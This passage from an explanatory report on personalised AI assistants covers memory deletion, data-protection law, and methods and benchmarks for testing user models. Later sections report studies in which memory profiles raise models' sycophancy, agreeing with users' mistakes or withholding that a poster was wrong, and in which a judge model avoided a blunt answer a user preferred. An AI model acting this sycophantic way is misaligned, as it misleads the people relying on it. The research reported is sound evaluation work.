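- prompt caches, database files, backups and change histories
- adapters, prefixes and shared models that learned from the conversation

In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a language model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 messages, and later memories can draw on earlier ones. According to the paper, deleted database rows and search entries can also remain in the files that held them. Version 2.2.1 of the memory system mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) proposes recording the source of each message so that the system can find and delete everything that followed from it.

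OpenAI tells ChatGPT users who want to fully remove a saved memory to delete both the entry and the chat where they first shared the information, then check the summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. Deleting the chat alone can leave the saved memory in place. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references without deleting the source. Turning memory off doesn't delete past chats, so ChatGPT may create new memories from them if the user turns memory back on.

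Even a system that deletes every direct copy of a fact may still be able to work it out. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long conversations. At least one message stated each secret, and others implied it only when combined. For Ana, the messages that imply it might be questions about her notice period, teacher training and school salaries. The researchers deleted the statement and everything derived from it, then tested whether the secret could be recovered by asking the assistant about it in the normal way and by giving the same language model all the surviving related records directly.

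In a system that stores every message word for word, the assistant answered 91% to 95% of the questions before deletion and 57% to 60% afterwards. When given the surviving records directly, the model still recovered 96% to 99% of the secrets. The researchers then had the model choose ten more messages to delete from twenty returned by a search. The assistant's success rate fell to between 8% and 11%, but 41% to 46% of the secrets could still be recovered from the records. Deleting at most five well-chosen messages would have been enough to remove any one secret, but the search often failed to find them.

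Zhang and colleagues deliberately included several clues to each secret, so these rates don't show how often ordinary facts would survive. They do show that asking an assistant whether it has forgotten something is a poor way to check. Wider searches would find more of the evidence, but Ana might then lose harmless messages about her pension along with those about her job search.

HyperTrace is a smaller example of the same problem. Shen and colleagues describe a simulated user whose interest in classics of African literature was labelled "do not remember". The system correctly learned not to assume that the user knew these books or wanted only African authors. But from the same exchange it also inferred an interest in postcolonial literature suited to discussion. That hypothesis had no label, so it entered the user's final profile. Shen and colleagues suggest that a request to forget should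 also suppress closely related hypotheses. They report only this case, so how often this happens is unknown.

To avoid inferring something again, a system needs a record of what not to infer, but a record such as "never mention that Ana was looking for another job" reveals the secret. Xu and colleagues' system, FENCE, uses broader rules. Users choose from 15 categories, such as health or sensitive career information, and conversations that fall into a chosen category stay out of memory. Every category is on by default, so a rule about careers wouldn't suggest that Ana had anything to hide. The 15 people who tried FENCE found it more usable and trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards, but it can exclude a useful preference that came up in the same conversation as sensitive information.

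### What deletion takes to recompute

After removing the relevant messages, the system can rebuild the summary from the rest. For eight months of Ana's conversations, this means reading about 1.44 million tokens in several passes, which would cost $2.88 at GPT-6 Sol's input price. Rebuilding helps with deletion because the source is gone, but it undoes a correction if the source remains. The system also needs to recalculate the hypotheses' weights from the remaining choices, including any weight that the deleted choices had already passed to long-term memory. Refitting the six reward weights takes almost no computing, and they probably held little information about her job search.

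Personal information is harder to delete once it has been trained into a model's weights. *Separable Expert Architecture* (Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach, 2026) describes a system that keeps everything learned about a user, including a small adapter, in a folder of 2 to 5 megabytes and never trains shared weights on personal data. Deleting the folder removes the user's influence without retraining anything. But this would delete all of Ana's preferences, so to forget only the job search, the provider would have to train a new adapter on her other examples. The provider would also need to delete the old training examples and any backups of the folder.

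Schneider and colleagues used four synthetic users to check whether answers generated without the folder matched those of an unpersonalised model. The answers passed 82% to 89% of the checks. The failures probably came from random variation in the text, since the personal data played no part in generating it. A provider could therefore delete Ana's adapter properly and still fail a test based on the model's answers.

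Such a design does not help if Ana's conversations or choices have already trained a model that everyone uses. This happens with PReF's shared features when existing users supply the training data. Deleting Ana's row of weights leaves her small influence on the features, and removing that influence exactly would require retraining them without her choices.

### Whether people use the controls

People don't always act when an assistant remembers something they want it to forget. Xu and colleagues surveyed only people who had wanted this. Some couldn't find the controls or the right conversation, and some did nothing because they didn't know what would work. Others deleted something but doubted that it had gone. Because of how participants were selected, the survey doesn't show how common these problems are among all users.

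In the study by Dash and colleagues, 25 people, or 38% of those with memories, had explicitly asked ChatGPT to change its memory at least once, but together they made only 84 requests. *Large Language Model Driven Recommendation* (2024), a review, cites older studies suggesting that edits can increase satisfaction and encourage further feedback when they improve the recommendations. An assistant could show Ana the benefit of correcting her profile by immediately rewriting its last answer.

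### What the law requires

Article 4 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. This includes numbers as well as text, so weights or an adapter stored under Ana's account count as personal data. Article 12 normally gives a provider one month to respond to her request, with up to two more months for complex cases.

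Article 15 of the GDPR lets a user obtain a copy of her data and information such as its purpose, recipients and source. The provider must present this clearly, and an unlabelled row of weights is unlikely to meet that requirement. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that a complex formula is not an adequate explanation of an automated credit assessment. That ruling concerned decisions with serious effects, so it doesn't directly cover an assistant's choice of tone.

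Article 16 gives Ana the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. An outdated employer is an easy case, but it is less clear how the right applies to an inference such as "probably dislikes detail". In *Nowak* (2017), the Court held that an examiner's comments are personal data about the candidate, so opinions and assessments can be personal data. It also held that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, and that a candidate cannot use the right of correction to change wrong exam answers. A provider might argue that a hypothesis accurately records what the provider estimated, even if the estimate is wrong. Ana could at least ask to add her own statement.

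Article 17 gives Ana the right to have her data erased when, for example, they are no longer necessary or she withdraws the consent on which their use depends. There are exceptions, including for legal claims, but a copy is not exempt simply because it is derived or hard to find. Article 20 gives her a narrower right to take data to another service. European regulators' guidance limits this right to data that a person provided or generated through use, so Ana could see an inferred profile but not be entitled to a portable copy.

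The law is less settled for models trained on many people's data. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024* concludes that such models are not always anonymous, so regulators must assess case by case whether someone could extract personal data from a model or obtain it through queries. If the original processing was unlawful, regulators can order measures including deletion of the model. The opinion does not set a general rule that providers must retrain a model after every valid erasure request.

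California's Consumer Privacy Act counts inferences used to build a profile as personal information. Since 2025, its definition has also included personal information contained in AI systems that can output it. But the Act's right of deletion covers information that a business collected *from* the consumer. That clearly includes Ana's message about looking for a job, but may not include an inference that she was unhappy at work.

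## Testing whether a user model works

Ana can correct every error in her profile and still get answers that are no better. The answers may even get worse, for example if the assistant brings up the Thirty Years' War when she asks about a mortgage. A developer therefore has to test both whether the profile is accurate and how it affects the system's predictions and answers.

### A test in six steps

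1. Split each user's history by time. Build the user model from the earlier conversations and test it on the later ones. A random split would let the system learn from choices that Ana made after the ones it has to predict. Some histories should include a change of preference, as those in HorizonBench do.
2. Hold out some users entirely. Shared parts, such as PReF's features or a trained summariser, may work only for the people whose data trained them.
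3. Run three alternatives on the same held-out turns: no user model, the user's latest few exchanges in the prompt, and another user's model. For a reward function, "no user model" means a pooled reward model trained on the same data.
4. Measure how often each version predicts the user's choice.
5. Have each version answer the same questions and compare the quality of the answers, ideally by asking the users, without telling them which version wrote which answer.
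6. Compare each profile with what the user says about themselves, for example in a survey.

Suppose a system correctly predicts 62% of choices with each user's own profile, 60% with the user's recent exchanges instead, 59% with another user's profile and 55% with no profile or exchanges. The user's own profile improves accuracy by seven points, but only three of those come from what is specific to the user. Another user's profile provides the other four, perhaps because most profiles ask for brevity and most people like it. The designer also has to decide whether a two-point advantage over recent exchanges justifies maintaining profiles.

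Measuring gaps this small requires large tests. If exactly one of the two versions is right on 20% of choices, a test of 1,000 choices measures the gap between them to within about 2.8 percentage points. Halving that margin takes 4,000 choices. These margins are optimistic because one person's choices tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 choices from 20 people are weaker evidence than 1,000 from 200.

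### Response alignment

Step 5 is hard to automate, because nobody knows how Ana would have rated an answer she never saw. Shen and colleagues compare the new answer with the ones the user did see. They define response alignment as

RA(y) = S(y, c⁺) − max S(y, c⁻)

where y is the new answer, c⁺ is the answer the user chose, the maximum runs over the rejected answers c⁻, and S measures how similar two texts are. In one version, S is the cosine similarity of the texts' embeddings. In the other, a language model scores similarity from 0 to 5.

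Suppose Ana asked for an email to a client and chose a two-line draft over a chatty one and a formal one. The system then writes the email twice more, once with her profile and once without, and a language model scores how similar each new email is to each of the three drafts.

| New email | Two-line draft (chosen) | Chatty draft | Formal draft | Response alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without her profile | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
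| With her profile | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

The profile raised the score by 3. An email that was as similar to a rejected draft as to the chosen one could score at most 0.

When a language model scored similarity on PRISM, HyperTrace was the only method with a positive average after the first 20 exchanges, at 0.07. HyPerAlign averaged −0.01, the running summary −0.14 and the latest five exchanges −0.22. Scores can run from −5 to 5, so HyperTrace's answers were very slightly closer to what users chose than to what they rejected.

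On PersonaMem-v2, every method scored below zero, from −0.44 for HyperTrace to −0.54 for the latest five exchanges. This is partly because the formula uses a response's highest similarity to any of three rejected answers, which will usually exceed its similarity to the one chosen answer. Even a response unrelated to the user's taste would therefore tend to score below zero, so scores are comparable only between methods tested on the same choices. The ranking also depends on how similarity is measured, as the running summary scored slightly higher than HyperTrace on this dataset when embeddings were used.

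Response alignment also treats the chosen answer as a target, though it was only the best of the options offered. If the system wrote Ana a better email than any of the three drafts, her score might not rise.

### When the measures disagree

Shen and colleagues applied all three measures to the versions of HyperTrace with parts removed, and the measures rank the versions differently.

| Version | Choices predicted | Response alignment | Profile score (0 to 5) |
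|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.4% | 0.074 | 4.19 |
| No skipping of uninformative exchanges | 50.5% | 0.094 | 4.25 |
| No gradual consolidation | 54.6% | 0.110 | 4.09 |
| Only the five current hypotheses | 54.9% | 0.031 | 4.17 |
| No topic labels | 55.7% | −0.050 | 4.12 |
| Full system, mixed models | 58.8% | 0.122 | 4.25 |

Removing either the filter for uninformative exchanges or the consolidation step lowers prediction but raises response alignment. The gains are only 0.02 and 0.04 on a ten-point scale, so they may well be chance. But the two measures can also differ because a profile recording that Ana prefers brief writing is enough to improve a draft, yet doesn't help predict which of two brief drafts she will pick.

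A designer should decide which measure matters before running the test. The test should measure how well the user model predicts choices if the system picks among finished drafts, and how good the answers are if the system puts a profile in the prompt. On these figures, the filter is worth keeping in either case because it doesn't clearly harm the answers.

The profile scores hardly vary, which suggests they are a weak test. A generic description can agree with almost anyone's survey, and many of the personas Ryan and colleagues checked did. Also scoring each profile against another user's survey would show how much of the agreement is specific to the user it describes.

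### Swapping profiles between users

*Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs* (Slanina, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports a swap test on PRISM. Slanina used each participant's ratings to estimate their sensitivity to six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and profanity. A Llama model then wrote eight answers to each of 200 PRISM prompts, and four selectors each picked the answer that best fitted the profile of the person who wrote the prompt. The error was the average difference in toxicity between the selected answer and the one that person preferred in PRISM.

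All four selectors reduced the error by 23–28% compared with an ordinary answer. The simplest uses a weighted distance and no language model. Slanina reran that selector on the same answers with other profiles.

| Profile used to select the answer | Average error | Limits exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own | 0.0143 | 41.2% |
| A random other participant's | 0.0144 | 44.5% |
| The average of all participants | 0.0135 | 42.8% |

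The ordinary answers had an error of 0.0198. Using each user's own profile improved on this by 28%, but a stranger's profile did almost as well and the average profile did better. Most of the gain came from choosing less toxic text for everyone. Without swapping the profiles, a developer could have reported the whole 28% as an effect of personalisation.

The last column uses a measure closer to what the profile records. It covers only the kinds of toxicity to which a participant was more sensitive than most, and counts how often the selected answer was more toxic than the one they had preferred. The participant's own profile did better than a stranger's on this measure, by a margin that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.0003). But average error showed no difference between the two profiles, whether or not it was weighted by sensitivity, and the advantage didn't appear with the two selectors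 based on language models. Because this was one of several measures tried, the result needs repeating on new data with the measure fixed in advance.

For a stricter test, the developer can swap in a similar person's profile. If Ana's profile works better for her than that of another mathematics teacher who reads history, it must contain something more individual than her job and hobby.

### Personalized RewardBench

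A ready-made benchmark would save developers some of this work. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built one from 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. The source data include each asker's earlier questions and a list of points they wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that covered the points and one that avoided them. A reward model is right if it scores the first answer higher.

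The two answers in each pair should differ only in how well they suit the user. Annotators rated the better-suited answers much higher for covering the points, at 4.8–4.9 out of 5 against 1.4–1.5. But they also rated those answers higher for general helpfulness, at 4.9–5.0 against 4.3–4.6, so a reward model can get some pairs right without knowing anything about the user.

Without any information about the users, Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 72.4% on the arts, 75.9% on lifestyle and 75.5% on society. When it also had the list of points, it scored 98–99%. Over 20 percentage points therefore depend on knowing the person, but the benchmark's headline scores mostly measure how well a model can do through general quality alone.

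Information about the users didn't reliably close the gap. Adding their raw history to the prompt made reward models less accurate, but training a model to infer the list of points from that history restored the accuracy and often raised it above the original level. Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of reward model, including VPL, PAL and SynthesizeMe, with and without a description of the user. The description helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but hurt in 10 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. The 3-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model without the description was the most accurate in all three areas. However, the benchmark has only one question per user, so methods that learn from a person's repeated choices could not work as designed.

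Ma and colleagues say their benchmark faithfully predicts how well a reward model steers a language model. They tested this with six reward models, using each to pick the best of 16 answers and to train a small language model by reinforcement learning. Spearman's rank correlation (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the resulting answers was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training. The correlations were lower for PRISM and Chatbot Arena comparisons, at 0.03 to 0.14.

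With only six models, correlations this low are indistinguishable from zero. The most accurate reward model also led to the best answers, but the least accurate one, at about 54%, came second both times. Without the top model, the correlation for picking answers would be −0.3. Rezk and colleagues found a similar gap between ranking accuracy and the quality of guided text. A developer can use the benchmark to rule out a reward model that does not account for users' needs, but still has to test the answers it leads to.

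### Whether LLM judges match users

Many of these tests use an LLM judge, which can do two different tasks. The first is applying a stated criterion, which judges do well. In 97.5% of pairs, the judge used by Ma and colleagues agreed with annotators on which answer better covered the points. In *The Severance Problem* (2026), judges agreed with two people in 194 of 200 verdicts on simple traits, such as whether a response asked questions.

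The other task is to stand in for a particular user, and the evidence there is much weaker. The annotators in Personalized RewardBench applied the same list of points as the judge, so their agreement with it doesn't show that the people who asked the questions would have liked the answers. HyperTrace predicted 61.4% of users' own choices on PRISM, most of which were between two options. The PRISM-X ratings showed that people don't always agree with themselves, so even a perfect judge would fall well short of 100%.

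Judges can also be wrong in a consistent direction. Two of Slanina's selectors were language models that ranked the eight answers using the participant's profile. Both tended to select safer text than the participant had preferred, and on the general toxicity scale GPT-5.4's error was nearly three times as large as Claude Sonnet 4.6's. For a question about which of two American presidents was more racist, one participant had preferred an answer that compared them directly. Claude chose an answer that was about as blunt, while GPT chose one that avoided the question.

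A second judge helps to check whether a result depends on the first judge's biases. Shen and colleagues used Gemini to judge GPT-5's output, since judges tend to favour their own writing, and Claude, as a second judge, ranked the methods in much the same order. But two judges can share a bias, and a judge can be consistent without being accurate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave very stable scores that correlated only weakly with human ratings. Before relying on a judge, a developer should collect a few hundred real user choices and check how often the judge makes the same choice as the user when given that user's profile.

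### What ratings leave out

Asking users avoids this problem, but people can like an answer that serves them badly. In *RELAY*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people without medical training read six summaries of health research. Experts wrote three of them. For the other three, each person first asked a chatbot questions, and GPT-5.2 then wrote a summary to suit that person.

Readers rated the personalised summaries higher than the expert summaries on all nine qualities, by an average of 0.29 points out of 5. They also understood the personalised summaries slightly better, with average test scores of 9.83 against 9.03. Personalisation may not be the cause, because readers always saw the expert summaries first and the two kinds differed in other ways too. But people who gave higher ratings did not understand more. The correlations between ratings and test scores were all between −0.08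 and 0.08, though a study of 50 people could have missed a modest relation.

Personalisation also made the summaries less accurate. Chan and colleagues generated further versions with five language models and checked whether medical papers supported the explanations the models added. For GPT-5.2, the share of supported claims fell from 64% without personalisation to 51% with a structured profile of the reader. Every personalisation method lowered this share for all five models. Satisfaction scores would not reveal this loss of accuracy, which resembles the personalisation tax on reward models.

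### Stored facts in the wrong place

A personalised answer can be accurate and still use irrelevant information about the user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models short lists of facts about a user along with a question. In 200 cases, facts from one part of the user's life had no bearing on a question about another, just as Ana's schooling has no bearing on her blood test. Such facts distorted the median model's answers in 53% of these cases, GPT-5.2's in 4% and a Qwen model's in 91%.

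These rates overstate the problem in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for cases that made models fail and counted a case as failed if any of three attempts went wrong. Under that rule, a model that failed half its attempts at random would fail 87.5% of cases. The controls are more informative because they show that particular facts led the models to fail. When the researchers swapped the lists of facts between cases at random, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12.

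A model can also avoid misusing stored facts by ignoring them. In another 100 cases, the question called for the stored facts. GPT-4o misused facts in 13% of the irrelevant cases but failed to use them fully in 53% of the relevant ones. Claude Opus 4.5 did well on both, with rates of 18% and 2%. The problem persists in newer models. The models that Lu and colleagues tested, including GPT-6 Astra, usually applied a preference even where it didn't fit.

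*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) adds repetition to the list of faults. An assistant that knows Ana likes history might suggest a museum for her birthday, her holiday and her school trip. The benchmark scores this as 1 minus the average similarity of answers to related but different questions. Its 1,700 questions also test for irrelevant facts and undue agreement. Adding memory lowered overall scores by 26% to 61%, and simple retrieval generally lowered them less than systems that build elaborate profiles. With GPT-4o-mini, the score fell from 83 without memory to 56 with retrieval and 40 with MemU, a system that organises memories into summaries.

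This happens partly because memory systems return stored memories even when none are relevant. The models then gave these memories more than twice as much attention per token as the user's question.

### Agreement with the user's mistakes

Sycophancy (undue agreement or flattery) is harder to detect from ratings because the user may enjoy it. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, making an average of 90 requests each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts from a forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the poster had done anything wrong.

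Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic answers 30% of the time when it had no information about the student. Adding a memory profile of the student raised that rate by an estimated 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. The prompt that supplied the profile also asked for personalisation, which may explain part of the effect. The judge agreed with the majority of three annotators 81.5% of the time.

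Jain and colleagues also tested conversations unrelated to the student. These raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini, so a long prompt can have an effect whatever it contains. A test that compares a profile only with an empty prompt would wrongly attribute this effect to the profile.

In a separate test, the students rated how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Their ratings rose by 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, but only when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. A more accurate user model can therefore make this kind of sycophancy worse.

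PersistBench has 200 cases in which a stored belief could bias the answer to a neutral question. The median failure rate was about 98%, and even GPT-5.2 failed 59%. The same reservations apply about how the researchers chose and counted the cases. A developer can test for the problem more directly with questions whose answers shouldn't depend on who is asking. If Ana's profile changes the date a model gives for the Peace of Westphalia, or its judgement of whether a proof is valid, the profile is doing harm. Tone should be tested separately, since Ana may want a kinder explanation of the same error. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) scores emotional validation separately from whether a response accepts the user's framing.

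### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to give the model fewer memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried two filters. One keeps only memories whose embeddings are similar enough to the question's, and the other has a separate language model choose which memories to keep. The table shows average failure rates.

| Memories in the prompt | Irrelevant facts used | Sycophancy | Useful facts missed |
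|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 88% | 19–20% |
| Chosen by a language model | 31% | About the same | 27% |
| At least 60% similar to the question | 0% | 14% | 97% |

The strict filter nearly eliminated both faults, but only by removing almost all of the memory. Instructions in the prompt gave a better balance between reducing the faults and keeping the memory. The best instruction, which an automatic search produced from examples of failures, was to sort memories by relevance and never treat the user's opinions as facts.

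Hu and colleagues tested five ways of checking or condensing memories after retrieval. The stronger methods raised scores on Hu and colleagues' own benchmark by up to 20% but lowered performance on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, by up to 8.5%. The gentler methods preserved memory but raised scores on the first benchmark by at most 6.7%. A test set should therefore include cases that require each of the four behaviours *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) distinguishes: ignoring a memory, limiting its influence, updating it and using it.

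Changing what the system stores may avoid the trade-off. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) identifies the extraction of memories from conversations as a main source of sycophancy. Suppose Ana says that the Peace of Westphalia was signed in 1658 and the assistant corrects her. A system that extracts memories only from her messages could store the mistake without the correction. The paper tests including the assistant's messages during extraction, and replacing extracted memories with a summary of the conversation. Both methods reduced sycophancy, and their accuracy on a version of LoCoMo was 75.2% and 75.7% respectively, compared with 73.6% for the original system. A prompt warning against sycophancy also reduced it but lowered accuracy to 72.6%.

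Tests of such remedies should run over several sessions, because agreement can build up as one conversation's memories feed into the next (*Memadapter*, 2026). *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) provides a benchmark for this buildup in personal agents that learn from their own experience. For Ana, the test would be to make the same mistake in September, accept the correction, and see which date the assistant uses in her lesson plan in October.
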